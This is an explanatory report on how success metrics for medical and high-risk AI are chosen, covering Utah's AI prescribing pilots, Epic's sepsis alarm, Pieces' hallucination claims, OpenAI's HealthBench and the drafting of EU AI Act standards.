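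The college is right about the metric. Concordance measures whether the AI behaves like a physician, but patients care about staying well. As with the melanoma app, the AI is marked down whenever it is right and the physician is wrong. A more direct test would compare outcomes, such as how many patients end up in hospital or stop taking their medicine, between patients who use the AI and similar patients who renew in the usual way.

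Such a study would need many more than 250 patients and take much longer than a review of paperwork. Concordance can be measured immediately, which is a good reason to use it in phase one, when a physician can still stop a bad renewal, but a much weaker reason to let the AI work alone.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes common standards that clinical AI would have to meet before it is used in patient care, much as physicians must train and pass examinations before being licensed. The AI office has listed a similar long-term option, in which AI would undergo federal evaluation and then a "digital residency" under state supervision.

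### The case for access

According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and rural counties typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents. People who run out of refills may stop taking their medicine. The office cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. A $4 renewal available at any hour could help people who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment. The office has also heard informally that patients benefit from the system's support for several languages.

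These figures show that the problem is large, but not how much of it the AI can solve. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 per cent of it to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes people who cannot afford the drug. After three months the office had no robust evidence of benefits. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect safety data first and measure economic and health effects later. That order makes sense, but it means officials defend the pilot partly by citing benefits they have not yet measured.

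The access argument does affect where the pass mark should be. A system that makes more mistakes than a careful physician could still do more good than harm for patients who would otherwise get no medicine at all, but even a few extra errors are hard to justify for patients whose own physician would otherwise review the renewal carefully. Utah's patients probably include both, and the concordance rate does not separate them.

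### The federal regulator stays out

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Public Citizen cites legal scholars who think that autonomous prescribing software probably counts as a device. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The AI office therefore largely decides alone, since the medical board can only advise and the FDA has not intervened.

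### The working group and phase two

Relations between the office and the board have improved since April. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the two had set up a joint working group. The office has also formed a healthcare advisory group that includes physicians, pharmacists and Mello, and it has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If the board sees these proposals before they launch, it could comment on the metrics as well as the results, which is much of what its April letter asked for. The office would still make the final decision.

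Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Accounts of the next phase differ. Under the signed agreement, physicians would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the AI issues it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) also describes review after the fact. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases. According to Dinsmore, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before sampling begins. The agreement lists nine classes, so this could require 2,250 reviews before the AI works alone across all of them. The parties can amend the agreement in writing, which may explain some of the differences.

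### Nolla and the first new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start treatments. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatment to adults after they complete a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the trial reaches 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

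| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement required | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95% |
| Limit on harm | No figure | No figure | No serious adverse events |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach a given number of patients and get the state's written approval. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that governs the pilot bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, and provides for the company to share data with outside auditors whom the office has vetted. Both provisions address complaints about the Doctronic pilot.

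Nolla's 95 per cent pass mark is lower than Legion's, even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. But acne treatments are less risky than many psychiatric drugs, and agreement with two independent physicians may be harder to achieve than agreement with one.

The limit on harm is the bigger advance, because it concerns what happens to patients. But the first stage is too small to test it well. If the treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 patients would be seriously harmed, and that chance would be higher for rarer harms.

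## Hospital software and medical chatbots: developers define their own measure of success

Many developers of medical AI can choose how to measure its success without anyone else's agreement. Epic Systems decided what counted as sepsis when it tested its sepsis alarm, Pieces Technologies decided which mistakes in its patient summaries were severe, and OpenAI recruited the physicians who wrote the criteria for a good chatbot answer. Hospital researchers later retested Epic's alarm, and the Texas attorney general investigated Pieces. In Utah, by contrast, companies proposed the metrics for their prescribing AI, but a state office had to agree to them.

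### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Epic sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, and in 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert.

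Epic reported that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure, which ProPublica also used for COMPAS, is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, published their own test of it. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, about the same as for COMPAS. The table shows the results of alerts at a score of 6 or more.

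| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18 per cent of all patients, and only 12 per cent of those had sepsis. Most of the septic patients it flagged had received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert could most plausibly have helped the other 183, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

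### What counted as sepsis, and when

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis and its onset were defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It also dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that the model therefore predicted sepsis that "was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". His team used definitions close to those from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out alerts that came too late to help. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

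Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Cull and colleagues, using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis at a different hospital, got an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model. That figure is at the top of Epic's range.

Timing matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, changing only which predictions counted.

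| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. One reason is that its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The test may slightly understate the model's performance, because an earlier cut-off leaves it with less data, and a doctor who orders fluids or a blood test does not always suspect sepsis. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same problem in two county emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7 per cent of cases,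 with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic replied that the Michigan team had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The company's statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also said the 183 patients might have been missed without the model. The objection to the threshold is weak because a Michigan hospital committee had chosen 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The AUROC also does not depend on the threshold.

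Epic had better evidence from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company says that emergency staff there gave septic patients antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the model's help, and that those patients had shorter stays and lived longer. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of benefit, which even a mediocre alarm may provide if staff respond to it well.

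Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Each hospital can now train the model on its own records. Epic also switched to the Sepsis-3 definition, which an international group of specialists had published in 2016. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), the company said doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it choose the definition.

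The new sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, versus 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the new model's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

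False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Two features of this test may make the model look more accurate than it is. First, Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases had counted as misses, the share caught there would have been 42 per cent instead of 60. Second, staff could see the alerts. As the researchers applied it, Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a false alarm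 into a correct prediction. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new model.

### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the new model without alerts on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They then compared its scores with three official or widely used definitions of sepsis.

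| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 (Medicare) | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 (international specialists) | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC) | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The number of septic patients more than doubles between the first row and the second, although both rows cover the same patients. The definition under which the model performs best also depends on the metric. Its AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its alerts are most often right under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic trained it on.

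A model's score can depend on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint, reports a score of 0.86 for the new model when each patient counts once, by their highest score, and 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. The patient-level figure would matter more to a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients, and the prediction-level figure would matter more to a nurse deciding whether a particular alert needs attention.

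Nobody has set a binding pass mark. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that alerts might be worth the interruption if about 60 per cent were right. In the silent test, fewer than 50 per cent of the new model's alerts were right at every threshold. Nobody requires hospitals to stop using the older version, either. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

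### Pieces and the "severe hallucination rate"

Epic used a standard metric, but Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, created its own. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent (the same figure as a percentage), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

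In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) had announced a severe error rate of less than 0.1 per cent, a limit 100 times higher than 0.001 per cent. The company also set a target of less than one severe error per million summaries, which suggests that it counted errors per summary. If so, a million summaries could contain up to 1,000 severe errors under the 0.1 per cent limit and up to 10 under the 0.001 per cent limit.

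Both rates count only the errors that the company classed as severe. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 3,000 errors, and reviewers grade 2,940 as minor, 59 as moderate and 1 as severe. The developer can advertise a rate of 1 per 100,000, although 3 in every 100 summaries may contain a mistake. If 40 of the moderate errors are wrong drug doses, and a second team of reviewers grades every wrong dose as severe, the rate for the same summaries rises to 41 per 100,000.

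The Texas Attorney General (2024) said in a press release that the state's investigation had found the advertised figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The release does not include corrected figures.

The settlement imposed no fine. Pieces must either explain what any metric in its advertising means and how it calculated the number or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that the company must disclose known or foreseeable harms and make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and that the state will check periodically until 2029. After one year, Pieces can ask the attorney general to lift the terms.

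Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations, not whether its products were safe, and that the industry had no common scale for grading hallucinations.

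The company was right about the missing scale, so Texas had no official definition of "severe" to replace the company's. The state acted under a law against deceptive trade practices, which let it object to a misleading number and demand that the company define the term. A hospital can now ask how Pieces arrived at its rate, but still can't easily compare that rate with a competitor's.

Several groups have since proposed scales. Abridge, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, grades unsupported claims as minimal, moderate or major under its internal guidelines. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) offers another system for classifying errors in medical summaries. Bednarczyk and 13 co-authors (2026) consider structured methods for assessing these risks still limited. They had a panel of eight experts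 adapt a technique that rates each kind of failure by frequency, severity and ease of detection. Detection is a useful addition because a severe error that any nurse would notice may do less damage than a moderate one that looks plausible.

### HealthBench: a good answer, itemised

A chatbot's answer to a health question is harder to grade than an alarm, because there may be many good answers. To grade such answers, OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, a test with 5,000 health conversations and nearly 49,000 scoring criteria. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians to write the criteria.

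Each conversation has a rubric that lists things an answer might do and assigns each one between −10 and +10 points. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks which items apply to the chatbot's answer. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a woman writes that her 70-year-old father has had a tight chest and been sweating for 20 minutes, and asks whether an antacid would help. An invented rubric might look like this:

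| Rubric item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that these can be signs of a heart attack | +5 | No | Yes |
| Asks about his medicines and past heart problems | +3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see whether an antacid works | −8 | No | No |
| Score out of 20 | | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |

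Answer B scores nearly as well as answer A, although it omits the one piece of advice that could save the man's life. If the physician had given the three lesser positive items 1 point each, A would have scored 85 per cent and B 23 per cent. Assigning the points is therefore as much a medical judgement as choosing the items.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical advice, sets out how a chatbot should behave, including when it should send someone to hospital, when it should ask for more information and how it should express uncertainty. The medical profession's codes set similar expectations for doctors. OpenAI chose the physicians, topics and scoring method for HealthBench, and no medical board had to approve the result.

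To check the grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' on whether answers met a set of common criteria. The grader scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and guessing would score around 0.5. It agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did in five of the seven themes. This is a respectable result for the grader, but it also means that physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a given criterion. The comparison did not test whether the criteria themselves were right.

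There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. A long answer has more chances to hit rubric items than a short one. An OpenAI model grades both OpenAI's chatbots and their competitors. The scores also measure only what a chatbot writes. Like Utah's concordance rates, they don't measure what patients do next or whether they recover.

OpenAI launched a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026, with tasks from clinical work such as documentation and research. A guide by the software vendor Respan (2026) lists these scores:

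| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Physicians without AI | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 36.1 |

Newer models have come out since. Rubrics give more points to thorough answers, and a doctor who knows what matters in a case may well write only that, so the physicians' 43.7 doesn't mean that doctors are wrong more than half the time.

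Respan also describes a test with quite different criteria. It used 500 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social background but kept the clinical facts the same. GPT-5 hallucinated in response to 65 per cent of the test's adversarial prompts, but only about 8 per cent when the instructions included a safeguard. In every run, it recommended unnecessary screening for several marginalised groups, and it recommended less advanced testing for people on low incomes. These differences would be hard to detect with a rubric that grades one conversation at a time, because each answer may look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer another patient got.

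### Who can overrule a developer

The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, which would let it reject a developer's evidence. But in 2016 Congress excluded some decision software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, for example, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Critics said the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

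The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation" and notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The next day the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

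Epic's alarm fits the exemption poorly. Its second version combines many decision trees, and a nurse with a deteriorating patient has little time to find out why the score rose. The 2022 guidance treated alarms for urgent conditions such as sepsis as devices, and the FDA has authorised at least one other company's sepsis tool. Yet Epic's first model had reached hundreds of hospitals by 2021 without FDA authorisation.

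The exemption is for software used by professionals, so it does not cover chatbots for the public. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to devices intended for patients. But a program is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and companies that sell general chatbots typically say that their products do not diagnose or treat anyone.

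A second federal body, the health department's technology office, certifies electronic record systems. From January 2025, developers of certified systems had to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including the training data and how the developer had tested validity and fairness. Texas required similar disclosures from Pieces. Hospitals could then see which measure the developer used, but the developer still chose it. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these disclosure requirements.

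In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should make someone responsible for AI, test tools for bias, monitor them after installation and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks. Hospitals would have a much stronger reason to follow it if it were a condition of accreditation, because they commonly rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments.

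### Who can test often enough

A practical argument for leaving the testing to developers and hospitals is that nobody else can do it often enough. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each health system, Wong and colleagues had to set the model's threshold at different levels, from 14 to 37. Each system had also trained the model on its own patients, so a good result in Cleveland is fairly weak evidence of how well the model works in Michigan. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system validate the model locally. Performance can also change later, as doctors change how they work or a hospital starts to treat different patients.

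Outside researchers work more slowly than developers. The first Michigan study used records that were about two years old when it was published, and the four-system test of the second version was published more than three years after Epic released that version. Chatbot developers replace their models within months, and they can quickly rerun HealthBench on each new one because software does the grading.

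Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them. Most of the hospitals that have published tests are large academic centres with their own data scientists, and a small rural hospital can't match those resources. A developer could run the tests for its customers, but it would then be checking its own product.

A model can also be tested often against criteria that the tester didn't choose. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's model on its own patients using definitions of sepsis written by two federal agencies and a group of specialists. Any hospital with the staff could repeat that test every month without giving Epic a say in what counted as sepsis.

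## The EU AI Act: private standards bodies write the technical criteria

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers less freedom to define success than American hospital software companies have. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, lending and policing and some medical devices. But the duties are broad, and the EU has asked two private standards bodies to turn them into criteria developers can test against. Employees of AI developers sit on the committee that does this work. The committee's first standard for the Act came out in July 2026. The same month, the EU postponed most of the duties, partly because the standards were late.

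### From a legal duty to a standard

The Act relies on a method that the EU has used for product safety since 1985:

1. The Act states a duty. Developers must use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on these subjects. It did so in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
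3. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts each standard. The national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC, such as Germany's DIN, comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. The law then presumes that a developer that follows this "harmonised standard" has met the duties it covers.

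The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a standard creates the presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. Developers may prove compliance without following the standard, but few are likely to try, because they would have to persuade the authorities that their own reading of "appropriate" is right.

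### What the Act leaves open for a recruitment tool

If the hypothetical hiring tool that passed on its impact ratio but failed on its error rates were sold in the EU, the Act would class it as high-risk. Its developer would have to examine the tool's data for bias and tell employers how accurate the tool is and by which metrics.

The Act establishes which qualities matter and what happens if a tool falls short. The authorities can order the developer to correct or withdraw the tool, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act leaves it to the standard to specify whether the developer should compare selection rates or error rates, whether managers' judgments or a skills test should supply the reference answers, and how large a gap is too large. The developer makes any of these choices that the standard leaves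 open.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, could leave a good deal up to the developer. James Davenport convenes the working group writing it. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, outline an early version that includes the heading "Measures of bias (help welcomed)", so the group was evidently still looking for metrics.

According to the summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what they specified for the system. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a developer.) There is a sensible reason for this wording, since every hiring tool is supposed to prefer some applicants, such as licensed nurses for a nursing job. But if the specification asks for ten years of unbroken employment and the tool therefore ranks mothers lower, the developer could argue that it wanted this preference, so the standard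 does not cover the resulting gap. That argument should fail under the Act itself, which requires developers to look for bias that leads to illegal discrimination, whether or not they intended it. The final standard would have to make that clear.

Developers of hiring tools, credit scores and nearly all other stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. If the team that built the tool does the assessment, it is not an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that even when a separate team does it, outsiders tend not to see the result as credible, partly because companies rarely publish it.

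The main exception is biometric identification, such as the face recognition that British police use. A developer that has followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, may assess such a system itself. Otherwise an outside assessor must check it.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and they tell participants in their code of conduct not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved.

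| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

This method misses members who do not mention the committee online. In its response, the European Commission (2025) said the committee had more than 200 experts but acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

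A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the survey and that the respondents may not be representative.

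Both counts could be roughly right, because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how many represent AI companies.

Headcounts also don't reflect differences in resources. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so place employees in several delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". The anecdote is anonymous, but a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC described seeing much the same thing.

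Civil society has some influence. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. One of them, Small Business Standards, convenes the working group on risk and quality management. But the grants are modest. ETUC, which represents workers, receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most of the experts described the barriers to meaningful participation as prohibitive, citing the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

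### How a draft passes or fails

In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and try to reach consensus. A finished draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which each national body gathers comments and casts a vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people and organisations in a member country can comment without belonging to its national body.

To pass, the draft needs the support of enough national members, and those members must represent a large enough share of the population. Support from many small countries or a few large ones may therefore not be enough. Normally the committee then works through the comments, and the members hold a second, formal vote on the revised text.

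In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed that if an AI standard did well enough in the enquiry, they would skip the formal vote and publish it, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". Skipping the vote saves months, but a valid objection from the public might have no effect on the version that developers follow.

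The first draft to face an enquiry under this arrangement, prEN 18286 on quality management, failed on both counts in January 2026 and received 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and a formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This is good evidence that national members do more than approve whatever the experts send them.

The revised standard, EN 18286, appeared in July. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". That claim is too generous, because the standard covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work, and a developer with excellent procedures could still sell a biased recruitment tool.

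The standards that bear directly on such a tool are further behind.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
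| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026, before the enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by June 2026, before the enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Due to go to the Commission by June 2026, before the enquiry |

The dates for the last three come from ETUC's February newsletter. The dates for the two drafts in enquiry come from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

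### The omnibus delay

Most duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the unexpected difficulty of compliance to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start in 2028. These dates are fixed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If the bias standard is still unfinished in December 2027, developers will have to decide for themselves what the Act requires.

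A late standard has thus helped to delay protection for job applicants by 16 months, although the committee has no power to suspend the law. Companies welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reports for banks in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed these demands without fixing the problem.

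The omnibus also made bias testing easier. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. An employer could therefore check its own recruitment tool by ethnic group. Many of New York's auditors could not do this properly because applicants' data were missing.

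### Private rules that form part of EU law

The EU's Court of Justice has clarified the legal status of these standards in two judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed rock that damaged a youth centre in Dublin. Ireland had adopted a European standard for that kind of rock. The court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard, though written by a private body, forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal.

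Judges therefore have final authority over what a harmonised AI standard means. The court also held that the presumption attached to the construction standard did not determine whether the rock met the terms of the builder's contract. By the same reasoning, a developer that followed the bias standard might still lose a discrimination case, because the AI Act's presumption covers only the duties in that Act.

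*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards, which national bodies normally sell. The Commission refused, to protect the sellers' commercial interests. The court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards on request once they have legal effect, but argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. If that is right, people have a right to see the bias criterion only after the committee has settled it. They can comment during the enquiry, but DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German draft on risk management.

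### Can a technical committee settle a question of rights?

Before the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observe that the Act is the first law to use such standards as evidence of compliance with fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC asked Corporate Europe Observatory, "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?"

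Nearly everyone agrees that a toy should not burn a child, so a committee writing a toy safety standard mostly has to find a good test. But people disagree about what makes a hiring tool or a risk score fair, as the COMPAS dispute showed, and a committee that chooses a fairness metric is taking a side. Legislators and judges usually make such choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute predicted in 2023 that neither the Act nor its standards would answer these legal and political questions.

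The Commission's first reply is that turning a law into specifications requires people who know how AI systems work, and many of them work in industry. This is a strong argument for having engineers design the tests but a weak one for letting them set the pass mark, because engineers can know how to measure a gap in error rates without knowing how large a gap job applicants should have to accept.

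Defenders of the system can also point to its procedure, which combines expert consensus, a public enquiry and national votes. The failure of the first quality management draft supports them. But the process is not equally open to everyone, because some participants can send several employees and outsiders cannot see who is present. On Vivien Schmidt's account of legitimacy, even a good procedure would not be enough.

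The Commission's review is a more substantial safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in place of a new one on quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 was based on a different understanding of risk. Its checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. ASB 018, the American standard for DNA software, would do badly on the first point because it lets each laboratory decide what is acceptable. After a standard takes effect, the European Parliament or a member state can still object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

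The Commission's review has limits. Its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. A maximum gap between two groups' error rates is both a technical detail and a judgement about discrimination, so it is unclear how far the Commission could go in changing it. If the committee sets no maximum, the Commission would have to decide whether leaving that choice to developers satisfies the Act.

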